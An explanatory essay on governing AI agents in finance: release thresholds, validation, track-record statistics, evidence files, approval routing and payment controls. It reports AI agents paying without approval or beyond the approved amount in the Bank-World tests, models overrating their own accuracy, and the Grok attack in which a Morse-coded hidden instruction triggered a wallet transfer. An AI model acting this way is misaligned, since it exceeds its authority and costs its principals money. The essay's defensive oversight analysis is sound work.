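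Damages are also a poor measure of the harm a chatbot does. If it gave the same wrong answer to 2,000 travellers and each lost C$650, they would lose C$1.3m in total. If one in 50 of them pursued a claim and won, the airline would pay about C$26,000. A company that counted only the C$26,000 when setting its release threshold would demand much less evidence than the harm justifies.

### Human judgement is noisy too

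Human judgement has so far served as the standard that AI has to meet, but that standard may be lower than organisations think. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters, the staff who set premiums, to price the same cases independently. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, equivalent to one quoting $9,500 and the other $16,700, so a customer's premium depended heavily on who priced the case. Among the staff who valued claims, the median difference was 43%.

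A model that always gives the same answer to the same case would end that lottery, and there is some evidence that consistent rules also predict better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies in medicine and psychology and found statistical methods about 10% more accurate than experts on average. But a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs, and in the credit experiment described earlier, a routine refresh reversed a refusal.

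A consistent model can also be consistently wrong. *Noise* uses a standard formula in which the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Suppose the best estimate of a provision, given everything knowable at the time, is £21m. The bank's analysts are right on average, but their individual estimates have a standard deviation of £4m. The model always gives £18m. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for one portfolio and for the total of 20 similar ones, assuming the analysts' errors are independent.

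| | One analyst | Average of five analysts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | None | None | £3m too low |
| Noise | £4m | £1.8m | None |
| Typical error, one portfolio | £4m | £1.8m | £3m |
| Typical error, total of 20 | £18m | £8m | £60m |

The model beats the analyst on a single portfolio but does much worse in the published total, because the analysts' errors partly cancel and the model's add up. Real analysts share some of their optimism, so the true gap would be smaller. In insurance pricing, errors in opposite directions don't cancel, because an insurer that quotes too much loses the customer and one that quotes too little loses money on the policy.

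The underwriting study is therefore a good argument against letting each employee decide alone, and for using a model where individual decisions need to be consistent. It is a weaker argument for publishing a model's figure without approval, because the underwriters priced cases from scratch and their disagreements don't show how well people review a figure produced by a machine. Disagreement among people also doesn't show that any particular model is unbiased.

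By the same arithmetic, the approver could be more useful making an estimate than saying yes or no. If a manager makes an independent estimate, as noisy as any analyst's, and the bank averages it with the model's, the bias falls to £1.5m and the noise to £2m. The typical error on one portfolio is then £2.5m, lower than for the manager or the model alone. But the manager has to make the estimate before seeing the model's £18m, because starting from that figure and adjusting it slightly would leave most of the bias in place.

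## The evidence required before release

An approver reviewing the AI system's £18m provision can look at how often the system has been right about similar figures, or examine the loans, assumptions and checks behind this one. A track record is convenient because a company can collect it once and use it for thousands of decisions, but it isn't enough for rare, large ones.

Suppose an agent has made 10,000 payments and ten of them were wrong, an error rate of 0.1%. It now proposes to pay $1,000,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. Only 20 of the earlier payments went to newly changed details, and eight of those were wrong. The relevant error rate is therefore nearer 40% than 0.1%, and with so few cases it could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. A company selling a subsidiary for the first time has no comparable cases from which to estimate an error rate.

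Evidence about the payment itself can increase confidence far more. Suppose the agent gets a more ordinary kind of million-dollar payment right 99.5% of the time, which is below the 99.8% release threshold for money the company can't recover. An employee phones the supplier on a number already on file, and the supplier confirms the bank details. If such calls wrongly confirm 2% of bad payments, the chance that this payment is wrong falls from 0.5% to about 0.01%. To show an error rate that low from a track record alone, the company would need about 30,000 payments without a mistake.

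The track record still matters because it supplies the starting error rate. If 40% of payments to newly changed details are wrong, the same call leaves a 1.3% chance of error, which is too high for an irrecoverable payment.

### Validation and US model-risk guidance

In banking, validation means testing whether a system is fit for a particular use. For 15 years, US guidance on validation came from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defined a model broadly, as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, even if some inputs are expert judgement.

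The OCC (2011) divided validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. For a provision model, specialists would ask whether it makes sense to predict defaults from unemployment and missed payments, keep checking that the model still works as borrowers change, and compare its forecasts with actual defaults. The regulators also wanted banks to test models under unusual conditions and with extreme inputs, to find where they stop working. They suggested reporting a range instead of a single figure, to avoid false precision.

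Their main principle was "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. They warned that a model's users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A manager whose bonus depends on profit has little reason to ask whether £18m should have been £23.4m.

In April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this advice. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation, but applies them more selectively. It now counts only "complex" quantitative methods as models, which excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks may do little more than list and monitor models they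 judge immaterial. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The revision does not cover generative or agentic AI, which a footnote describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It does cover other AI, such as a conventional credit-scoring model. Under the 2011 definition, a language model that turned loan files into a default rate would probably have counted as a model. If a bank now uses a language-model agent to propose payments and a rule-based program to check them, the guidance covers neither, because the agent is generative and the program's rules are fixed. The regulators leave banks to decide, through their general risk management, what controls such systems need. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the regulators planned to ask for information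 about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", mainly generative and agentic AI. It suggests that uses with worse potential consequences may need more independent validation. By that standard, a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks, but it lists reversibility among the factors a bank may consider and suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

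### How long a track record has to be

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives each of 100 payments a 98% chance of being correct, about 98 of them should be correct. A company can test this by grouping past payments by the system's stated confidence and counting the errors in each group.

Good calibration is not enough. A system that assigns every payment 99.5% confidence and is right 99.5% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help an approver find the bad payments. Calibration is also hardest to test at the high confidence levels that matter most for irrecoverable payments. On average, 1,000 payments contain two errors if true accuracy is 99.8% and five if it is 99.5%, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

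When a run has no errors, statisticians use the rule of three, a shortcut for the formula that Lonkar gives. If the true error rate is η, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − η)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives about 3/η, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n cases produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 3/n.

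| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at 200 payments a month |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6 weeks |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 7½ months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 12½ years |

The 95% means that a system with an error rate of 0.2% would get through 1,500 cases without a mistake about one time in 20. If the company restarted the count after every failure, such a system would have about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The company should count every case instead. With one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so showing an error rate below 0.2% takes about 2,400 cases.

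Many good systems will need that longer test, because an agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 cases without an error.

A "clean" case may also contain an error that nobody found. If the company's checks catch 60% of wrong payments, it needs about 2,500 apparently clean cases to support the 0.2% bound. Without this adjustment, a company whose checks miss many errors could overestimate its agent's accuracy.

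Combining separate checks lets a company demonstrate a very low error rate with far fewer tests. If the agent handles 600 payments without an error, that supports an error rate below 0.5%. If employees also make test calls about 150 payments known to be wrong, and none of the calls wrongly confirms one, the company can conclude that calls miss less than 2% of bad payments. Together, these 750 tests support a combined error rate of about 0.01%, though with slightly less than 95% confidence. This holds only if employees are no more likely to miss the bad payments that the agent misses than to miss other bad payments.

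### When the record stops applying

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying evidence of reliability to a specific deployed agent, defined by its model version, surrounding software, tools, access rights and operating environment, among other things. Updating the model, adding a tool or widening access can void the evidence or narrow what it covers. Some changes would require only a partial retest, and others would require no retest.

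Frequent updates make it almost impossible to collect a long record from live payments. If the model changes every three months, a company making 200 payments a month gets only 600 cases per version, enough to show at best that the error rate is no higher than 0.5%. The company can instead keep a set of 1,500 past payments with known answers and test each new version on them before use. But developers who keep adjusting the agent until it handles those payments correctly will learn little about how it handles others, and fraudsters will invent methods that the set doesn't contain.

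Hsu and colleagues also distinguish evidence by who produced it. A company can assert that its agent stays within its limits, test this in its own environment, or have an independent assessor run the same tests. They would refuse to certify an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement, even if its average performance is high. Their proposal is a working draft. It covers whether an agent operates reliably within set limits, so it would not settle whether a 2% default rate is sensible.

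Even a long record of an unchanged system is weak evidence about unusual cases. The rule of three assumes that future payments come from the same mix as the tested ones, so a clean run of 1,500 domestic invoices shows very little about the first payment in a takeover. The company can add invented cases, such as forged invoices and duplicates in another currency, but 300 clean results on those support a 1% bound only for the kinds of fraud it thought of.

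### How well current models do financial analysis

*FrontierFinance* (2026), a public benchmark released in August, tests AI agents on professional investment research. The agents must gather evidence from public sources, analyse causes and write a detailed report to a strict standard of accuracy. Among frontier models run with open-source software, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 49.2%. Kimi K3, the best model with openly available weights, scored 46.4% at less than a quarter of the cost. A system built by Samaya, the company behind the benchmark, achieved the highest overall score, 56%, and cost less than half as much to run as Fable 5.

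Systems with these scores could still make many errors, but a company can't use the scores directly in the release threshold. A score of 49.2% doesn't mean that a given report has a 49.2% chance of being right, or that a company would lose money on the rest. Newer models may also do better. Samaya's result is a good reason for a company to test the whole system it plans to use, since a model's score may depend on the software around it.

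The benchmark paper *FinProBench* (August 2026) criticises earlier tests for rarely requiring agents to produce complete professional work, such as a valuation model or a compliance analysis. Passing finance exams may therefore be little evidence that a model can do this work.

Even with complete work to grade, someone has to decide what the right answer is. Song and Bai (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, used 1,001 professional valuations of 922 companies. When they graded different analysts' models of the same company against each other, the median score was only 0.33. A test that treats one analyst's answer as correct would therefore mark down other professionals as well as AI agents. Song and Bai instead check a valuation model's mechanics with fixed rules and compare the figures that depend on judgement with the range professionals use.

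One study found that AI agents are far better at building financial models than at choosing the company-specific assumptions that drive value. Further training did not close the gap. For the provision, this suggests that reviewers should spend less time checking the arithmetic and more time checking the 2% rate. Comparing that rate with those professionals would choose can catch an unusual assumption, but not an error the whole profession shares. It may also fail to distinguish 2% from 2.6%, since both could fall within the range professionals would choose.

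### Three levels of evidence file

The evidence file contains the sources, checks, uncertainty and alternatives that the approver receives with a recommendation. It can have three levels, each including everything in the levels below it.

| Level | What it adds | For a $1,000,000 payment | For the £18m provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources and rules | Links to the documents used, and the results of automatic checks | Invoice, order and supplier record; no duplicate; amount matches the order | Loan list agrees with the ledger; no loans missing |
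| 2. Independent recalculation | A new calculation from original records, outside confirmation and a range of reasonable results | Amount due worked out from the contract and delivery records; supplier confirms bank details by phone | Another team's estimate, made before it sees the £18m; effect of default rates from 2% to 2.6% |
| 3. Challenge and undoing | The strongest contrary case, alternatives and a plan for undoing the decision | Reasons to suspect fraud; option of a test payment; whom to call at the bank, and how fast | Case for £23.4m; who would correct the figure and tell lenders |

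Software can assemble most of a level 1 file. Each link in the file should lead to the exact line or clause that supports a figure, so the approver doesn't have to search a 90-page contract. A forged invoice can still pass every level 1 check if the fraudster has copied the right order number.

At level 2, the person or program repeating the calculation has to start from the original records. If the agent reads £18,400 on an invoice as £78,400, a recalculation using the agent's extracted figure will repeat the mistake. If a figure depends heavily on judgement, someone also has to choose the main assumptions afresh.

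The strongest contrary case at level 3 should identify facts that would change the decision. For example, the approver can check a claim that the largest local employer has announced a closure and that the model's data ends before the announcement. An objection such as "the economy could weaken" is too general to help, because it is true every year. A company can ask a language model for a first draft, but a model told to argue against a payment will always produce an argument, so the approver needs to know whether the objection is true and whether anyone has answered it.

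The plan for undoing a decision should name the person who will act, the deadline and the contact at the bank, and estimate the recoverable share and the cost of recovery. More than five hours passed between Citibank's discovery of the Revlon mistake and its first requests for the money. A legitimate company paid by mistake might still have the money after that long, but a fraudster would use the time to move it. The approver should know before release if the paying company won't be able to recover anything.

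Gathering more evidence isn't always worth the cost. After the phone call, the million-dollar payment has about a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so the remaining expected loss is about $100, and it would make little sense to spend $1,000 of staff time on a contrary case. The same $1,000 could be well worth spending on the provision, because no phone call can settle that disagreement.

### Confidence, explanations and second opinions

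An agent can easily add its own confidence score and a fluent account of its reasoning to the file, but neither deserves much weight. The governance adviser Shankar S called a confidence score the system's "testimony about itself" in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board. If a company calls in a person only when confidence is low, an agent that is confidently wrong will never trigger a review. The submission proposes checking whether the review trigger, the information the reviewer sees and the reviewer's means of stopping the action are each independent of the system.

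A low confidence score is a useful reason to examine a recommendation more closely, and it takes little effort to obtain. A company can test the score's calibration on past cases. Even so, a high score is a much weaker reason to skip a check than a low score is to add one, especially when the case is unlike those in the test.

An AI may give a convincing explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. In Han's example of a loan application, one agent retrieves the file, another summarises the risk and a third decides. If the second agent leaves out some of the applicant's income, the third can give a sensible explanation for a refusal that was based on incomplete information. Keeping more explanations doesn't help if they don't reflect what drove the decision.

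The approver can still use an explanation as a list of claims to check. If the system attributes its estimate of a 2% default rate to low unemployment, someone can look up the unemployment rate, then raise it in the input and run the system again. If the estimate barely changes, unemployment probably wasn't the reason. Where explanations are unreliable, Han recommends relying more on limits on what the agent can do, for example by requiring a person's approval before it closes a money-laundering alert. That approval will add little if the person sees only the same unreliable explanation.

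A second model can catch some of the first model's errors, but companies may overestimate how many. Suppose the first model gets 0.5% of payments wrong and the second catches 90% of those errors. Then 0.05% of payments would still be wrong, which is below the 0.2% maximum for an irrecoverable payment. Now suppose the second model makes half of the same errors as the first, such as accepting a forged invoice. It catches none of those and 90% of the rest, so 0.275% of payments are still wrong, which is above the maximum.

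Using a second model from another developer may reduce shared errors, but both developers may have used similar training data. Giving the second model different information is often more useful. For example, a model that compares the account number on an invoice with the bank's record of the account holder can catch a forgery that models reading only the invoice would miss.

Many companies also depend on the same systems. Han examined records of 24.4 million US mortgage applications to 4,487 lenders in six large states between 2019 and 2023. Each year, two systems owned by government-sponsored mortgage companies accounted for between 77.7% and 90.0% of automated credit decisions. A lender that checks its result against a competitor's may therefore be consulting the same system twice. The records show how concentrated the market is, but not how often the lenders made the same mistakes.

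### The verifiability gap

In work published in August 2026, Han argues that the burden of proof grows with an AI system's authority. The argument rests on a "verifiability gap", the difference between the evidence needed to justify a decision and the evidence the organisation has kept, or zero if it has kept enough. For example, an examiner may ask a bank exactly why an agent refused a loan six months earlier.

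The bank can answer by explaining what drove the decision or by reconstructing how the system reached it, and some examiners may want both. The bank controls much of the evidence for an explanation, since it can save the inputs, tool results and messages between agents. Reconstruction is harder when an outside provider runs the model. Han points out that fixing the model's version doesn't preserve everything around the model, and the provider may withdraw settings the bank would need to repeat the run.

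Han uses information theory to show why the bank can't reconstruct a decision from its outcome alone. Suppose eight equally likely routes through a chain of agents could have led to the same refusal. The bank needs at least three bits to identify the right one, since three yes-or-no answers distinguish eight possibilities. If it kept only the refusal, no later analysis can recover the route. Storing more data won't necessarily help, because the extra data may have nothing to do with the route.

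A bank can close the gap by saving better records, by preserving the model, data and settings needed to repeat the decision, or by giving the agent less authority. Saving the evidence file at release achieves much of the first option and protects the approver, since nobody can later add a justification. Saving the file requires storage and staff time, and Han expects stricter record-keeping to make systems slower and less flexible.

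Han's experiments use 32 constructed financial cases and a set of real credit applications to examine how banks lose the ability to reproduce decisions. They therefore support the warning about provider updates more directly than the claim that authority should rise only with evidence. Han also recognises that a reproducible system can be useless, because it may give the same answer every time without distinguishing between applicants.

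The verifiability gap doesn't measure whether a decision was right. Authority is only one reason to ask for more evidence. Han expects stricter limits for higher-stakes tasks, but the four levels of authority don't measure the stakes. An agent that issues £5 refunds on its own has more authority than a system that recommends the £18m provision, yet the bank should want much more evidence for the provision.

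## Routing each recommendation to the right level of approval

A bank that wants much more evidence for an £18m provision than for a £5 refund needs a rule that its software can apply to every recommendation. It could rate each recommendation low, medium or high for size, judgement, outside reliance and irreversibility. It would then have to turn the four ratings into one level of approval, either by adding them up or by using the highest.

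### Why adding scores fails

Suppose a low rating scores 0, a medium rating 1 and a high rating 2, and a recommendation that scores at least 5 out of 8 in total goes to a senior approver.

A listed company's agent drafts a one-line notice telling shareholders that they can buy new shares at a discount until 14 March, but the offer closes on 12 March. The notice scores 0 for size, because if 300 shareholders reply on 13 March and each misses a gain of £40, the total loss of £12,000 is small for the company. It scores 0 for judgement, because anyone could check the date in a minute. It scores 2 for outside reliance, because thousands of shareholders will trust it, and 2 for irreversibility, because the offer will have closed before anyone complains. Its total is 4, so no senior person sees it.

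By comparison, an internal sales forecast used to plan next year's hiring scores 2 for size, 2 for judgement, 0 for outside reliance and 1 for irreversibility, since the company might hire a few too many people. With a total of 5, it goes to a senior approver, even though managers can revise it next month.

Lowering the cut-off to 4 would catch the notice, but also every recommendation with four medium ratings. Changing the weights wouldn't fix this either, because in any sum a low rating on one property offsets a high rating on another. The date was easy to check, but that doesn't help shareholders if nobody checked it.

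Risk matrices can have the same flaw. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate a use of AI by how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A use with low influence and serious consequences is rated only "medium", and their scheme leaves it unclear whether a person should then approve each output or just monitor the system. A bank could get its £18m provision rated "medium" by describing the model as one input among many, even if managers nearly always adopt the model's figure.

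If the level of approval depends on the highest of the four ratings, a recommendation rated low on every property can go ahead without approval. It needs one approver if its highest rating is medium, and a senior approver if any rating is high. Under this rule, the shareholder notice goes to a senior approver, who needs a minute to check the date.

This rule is too strict for small payments. A company may be unable to recall a £40 bank transfer, but it can't lose more than £40 on it. So the rule should exempt payments of the company's own money below its approval limit, as long as their total is also capped. If the company set that limit assuming it would recover nothing, the limit already allows for irreversibility. The exemption shouldn't cover payments to recently changed bank details, where mistakes are much more common. It also shouldn't cover statements like the notice, because the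 loss falls on the people who trusted them.

The rule is also crude because it treats one medium rating the same as four. A company can use the total score to raise a recommendation's approval level, but should never use it to lower one.

### Five cases

The table applies the rule with an approval limit of £15,000. Size is medium above that limit and high above £150,000. Judgement is medium if records settle the facts but someone has to weigh them. Outside reliance is medium if one known person or company will act on the decision, and high if many will. The evidence levels are the ones used in the evidence file, where level 1 covers sources and automatic checks, and level 3 includes a contrary case and a plan for undoing the decision.

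| Recommendation | Size | Judgement | Outside reliance | Irreversibility | Evidence | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code a £600 repair invoice | Low | Low | Low | Low | Level 1 | None, with later sample checks |
| Refund £40 by bank transfer | Low | Low | Low | High | Level 1 | None, within a daily cap |
| Pay a supplier £300,000 after its bank details change | High | Low | Low | High | Level 3 | Senior approver |
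| Refuse a £20,000 loan | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Level 2 | One loan officer |
| Publish an £18m provision | High | High | High | High | Level 3 | Senior approver or committee |

If the scores were added, the £300,000 payment would total 4 and would not go to the senior approver. The payment needs level 3 evidence because a successful phone call still left a 1.3% chance of error in the earlier example of newly changed bank details. That is an expected loss of £3,900 on £300,000 if none of the money can be recovered, so a test payment is well worth making.

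The loan refusal is rated medium for irreversibility because the applicant may lose the car the loan was for. If the loan were for a house, the rating would be high and the refusal would go to a senior approver. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate AI loan approval as high risk and give the final decision to a loan officer or risk manager, who can allow for things like a recent job change. They also say that credit approvals typically need a person to review the AI's output. A bank following them would have to choose whether its officer makes the decision or reviews the AI's.

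### Other published rules

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a rule in which any one of three conditions is enough to send an action to a person:

p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

Here p is the chance that the action succeeds, τ is the lowest acceptable confidence and B is the amount the agent may spend on its own. The £300,000 payment meets two of these conditions. But if the model's confidence is high enough, the loan refusal may meet none, because it costs the bank nothing and the bank can withdraw it. The provision could also go ahead without approval for similar reasons. A company could add refusals and publications to its list of irreversible actions, but it would still need another rule to decide how senior the approver should be.

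In *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, Sisodia (2026) combines consequence and reversibility and compares them with how well someone can independently verify the output.

| | Weak verification | Strong verification |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, hard to reverse | People decide, and AI mainly finds information and models scenarios | AI may recommend or prepare an action, but a person must sign off |
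| Minor, easy to reverse | People check AI output before using it | AI may carry out selected actions within limits |

The matrix separates two cases that the highest-rating rule treats alike. A company can verify a supplier's bank details, so an agent may prepare the £300,000 payment for signature. Nobody can verify a forecast default rate on the day, so people should choose the provision themselves and use AI for the loan data and scenarios. This distinction is a useful addition because having the right approver may not be enough if the AI has already set everyone's starting figure. The matrix is less helpful for decisions that are large but easy to reverse, or small but permanent, because consequence and reversibility share one axis. Sisodia calls it a synthesis framework, not a regulatory standard, and reports no measurements of how well it works.

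Companies also need to be careful about how they combine policies. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for payments by AI agents, approves a payment if any matching policy permits it. If one policy caps payments at £5,000 and a broader one allows up to £500,000, a £300,000 payment goes through. The protocol therefore requires human authorisation for any change that broadens an agent's permissions. If the most serious property is to determine the level of approval, any policy that requires review must be enough to hold the payment, even if another policy permits it.

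### Setting the cut-offs

Much of this literature proposes designs without measured results. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes that the degree of human control depend on the amount, the risk and reversibility, but leaves the thresholds to be calibrated later and reports no empirical results. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, tested the core of a policy-checking program, which reached decisions in millionths of a second, but has not yet tested the full system against a live agent benchmark. Results like these show that a design can run, but not that a company using it would lose less money.

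A company can roughly estimate the effect of an approval limit by applying it to last year's payments. Suppose it made 12,000 payments and now knows which ones were wrong. A £15,000 limit would have sent 1,800 payments to a person, including 12 of the wrong ones. A £30,000 limit would have sent 700, including ten of the wrong ones.

The lower limit adds 1,100 reviews, which cost £44,000 at £40 each. It also covers two more mistakes of at most £30,000 each. If reviewers catch 60% of mistakes, the extra reviews save at most £36,000 on average, which is less than they cost, so the higher limit is better. But two mistakes are not much evidence, and the records leave out errors that nobody found, so the company should repeat the exercise every year.

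### From proposal to payment

Once a company has a rule, its software has to apply it before any money moves. The £300,000 payment might go through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the payment, giving the payee, account, currency, amount, reference and reason. It can't send the money itself.
2. A separate program classifies the proposal from the company's own records, and finds that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday.
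3. The program holds the payment and notifies the approver.
4. The software assembles the evidence file, and an employee phones the supplier on the old number and adds the result.
5. The approver approves or refuses the payment, or asks for a change.
6. Just before the payment run, the program rechecks the bank details, the approver's authority and any new holds.
7. The payment system executes the approved instruction once.
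8. The program records the proposal, ratings, evidence, decision and outcome in a log that the agent can't edit.

The second step can produce more than a yes or no. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, the policy program returns a decision and a list of duties, such as getting a person's approval or creating an audit record. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous agents, sends every irreversible action to a person for approval, even if it appears to comply with the rules. The request includes the intended action, the rule that triggered the request and the agent's reasoning. Naming the rule is especially useful because an approver can tell where to look from "bank details changed yesterday" but not from "high risk".

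Approvers also need options beyond approving or rejecting. Tallam lists six ways to intervene: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. For example, the approver could allow only a £1 test payment, or defer the decision until the supplier confirms its details. If the approver changes the amount or the account, the software should treat the result as a new proposal and send it to someone else, so that the same person isn't both maker and checker.

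The log needs protection because agents can accidentally damage records. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four AI models on simulated banking tasks. In 31 of 32 attempts at an equipment-financing task, the agents replaced an existing review note and lost its statement that the supporting materials were already attached.

### Why the proposing model shouldn't classify

If the agent that proposes a payment also decides whether it is routine, one mistake can affect both decisions. An agent that accepts a forged invoice as real will probably also rate the payment as low-risk. Developers who reward an agent for finishing tasks quickly may train it to avoid ratings that cause delay.

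Models also differ widely in when they escalate a decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on tasks that included loan approval. It told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half of its decisions. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which are from the same family. For two other models it was over 100%, so on the fitted trend they would escalate most decisions even if the prediction were certain to be right. A company that leaves escalation to the model could therefore change its approval policy by accident when it switches models.

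When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Newer models may do better, and training helps. One small model learned to apply the correct rule almost perfectly when it had the accuracy figure, but its score fell to about 84% without the figure. Even a well-trained model therefore needs a reliable error rate from an outside source.

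In Goujon's solution, nothing an agent reports about itself may loosen a control. In an example about price discounts, the agent scores how well its proposal fits the company's goals. A low score reduces the maximum discount, a high score never raises it, and a missing score counts as low. A payment system could work the same way. If the agent reports doubts, the payment goes to a person, but if the agent describes the payment as routine, the controls stay the same.

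Facts that loosen controls have to come from a source that neither the agent nor outsiders can influence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attacker who raised the chatbot Grok's permissions by sending a digital membership token to its crypto wallet. The attacker then had Grok decode a Morse code message and pass the transfer instruction hidden in it to a bot with direct access to a wallet. The bot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000.

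Company records can show a payment's amount and when the bank details last changed. They are less help with judgement and outside reliance, since they don't show how many people will rely on a notice. A simple workaround is to classify by destination, for instance by giving anything bound for the company's public website a high rating for outside reliance, whatever it contains.

### What an approval covers

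In nine of the *Bank-World* tasks, agents had to get approval through a queue before making payments or taking other financial actions. Rupawalla found that they broke this rule in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they went ahead, or 16%. They acted without prior approval in 31 attempts, exceeded the approved amount in five and paid $20.47 too little in five. Violations ranged from 17 of 64 attempts for Gemini 4 Argon to none of 67 for Grok 4.7. In one attempt, Gemini had approval for only $43,650 but transferred $51,800 after seeing that its revised request was still pending, though it waited in another attempt at the same task.

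A program that compared each payment with its approval could have blocked all of these, but only if the approval was specific enough. In another task, agents had to divide $40,000 among three partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, they paid out exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little. An approval for "$40,000 to the partners" would have matched those payments, so the approval needed to list each partner's account and amount.

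The agent insurance paper describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde. A stranger asked it for about $320, and it sent them its whole holding of one token, which its operator valued at about $450,000. A check on the amount or the recipient could have caught the error without anyone working out why the agent made it.

Exact approvals become tedious if every small change requires a new one. *ActWithin* (2026), a design for batches of payments, lets the payer approve some changes in advance. The payer fixes the funding account, currency, recipient, amount and reference for each payment. The payer can also list replacements that the agent may use without asking again, and limit how many it uses. Someone has to write that list carefully, since the paper doesn't validate any way of deriving it from past logs or written instructions.

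An approval also needs to expire, because evidence gets old. If a manager approves a payment at ten for the four o'clock run, the approval should lapse that evening. Goujon proposes single-use permissions for the software itself that expire in under a second. A person's approval can last for hours, as long as the software issues the short permission only after the final recheck.

### Why silence should mean hold

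*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent ask a person a question and continue with a default answer if nobody replies in time. In its example, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one, so the agent asks what to do. A default is reasonable there if the company can easily reinstate a cancelled order. The default for the £300,000 payment should be to keep holding it.

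An approver who doesn't respond may be ill or in a meeting, so silence isn't evidence that a payment is right. If approvers miss one request in ten, a company that treats silence as consent releases a tenth of its riskiest payments unchecked. A fraudster could make a missed request more likely by sending a false invoice just before a public holiday. In Tallam's design, an action goes ahead only if every control that applies to it has explicitly allowed it, so the action is also held if a control program crashes.

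Holds need time limits too, since late payments have costs. The software could remind the approver after an hour, ask a deputy after two and cancel the request at the end of the day. The agent would then have to propose the payment again with up-to-date evidence. In CHAP's end-of-shift handover, one person passes on the status, next step and obstacles, and the task moves only when a colleague accepts it. This prevents the common problem of two people each assuming the other is dealing with a request.

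### When routing goes wrong

If the software rates a recommendation too low and releases it automatically, nobody may notice the mistake, because no person sees it. The company can look for such cases by having someone reclassify a random sample of automatic releases. If 1% of all automatic releases should have gone to a person, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Any type of action the software doesn't recognise should go to a person by default.

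Goujon also treats a policy program that never refuses anything as a warning sign. The same applies to human approvers, but only over many reviews. If 0.5% of proposals are wrong and approvers catch 60% of those, they should correctly refuse about three in 1,000. The chance of making no correct refusals would be 55% over 200 reviews and 5% over 1,000.

Facts can also change after approval. If the supplier's bank details change again at noon, the recheck should cancel the morning's approval and send the payment back for classification. The recheck has to use current information. Goujon's example policy rejects background information that is more than 60 seconds old. But no recheck can catch a change that never reached the company's records, so before publishing the provision, someone should ask whether anything important has happened since the committee met.

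Emergencies are harder because the usual checks may be too slow or may have stopped working. Goujon would let agents continue with a short list of pre-approved actions if the central policy program fails. The list has quotas, expires quickly, and excludes irreversible actions and high-stakes financial ones. An outage would therefore stop the £300,000 payment. That is fine if the supplier can wait until tomorrow, but for wages due today the company needs a manual procedure, such as two authorised employees using the bank's own website, and a list of the payments that qualify.

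An emergency can justify a quicker decision or a different approver, but it doesn't justify dropping the second person, since fraudsters often invent urgency. Someone should review each emergency payment on the next working day. If the company uses the emergency procedure 30 times a month, its normal approvals are probably too slow.

Staff also need to be able to stop an agent quickly. Goujon keeps the emergency stop independent of the system that authorises actions, so that a fault in that system doesn't disable the stop. Designated staff can tighten a policy immediately, but a new policy needs two people's signatures, which makes it easier to restrict an agent than to give it more freedom.

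Long delays can build up even when every rating is right. Suppose an approver can handle an average of ten requests an hour. Under a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from request to decision is 1 / (10 − requests per hour) hours. That is 30 minutes at eight requests an hour, but two hours at nine and a half. Cutting the number of requests by about a sixth therefore reduces the average time to a quarter of what it was.

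Approving everything is the worst response to a long queue of approval requests. Roitman suggests that overloaded agent systems openly reject new tasks instead of letting them pile up. A company could similarly stop its agent from proposing payments that aren't due for weeks, and put requests with a confirmed deadline first. It should also find out which rule produces the most requests. If half of them come from suppliers correcting typos in their addresses, for example, the company can stop treating an address change like a change of bank details.

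## Who should hold release authority

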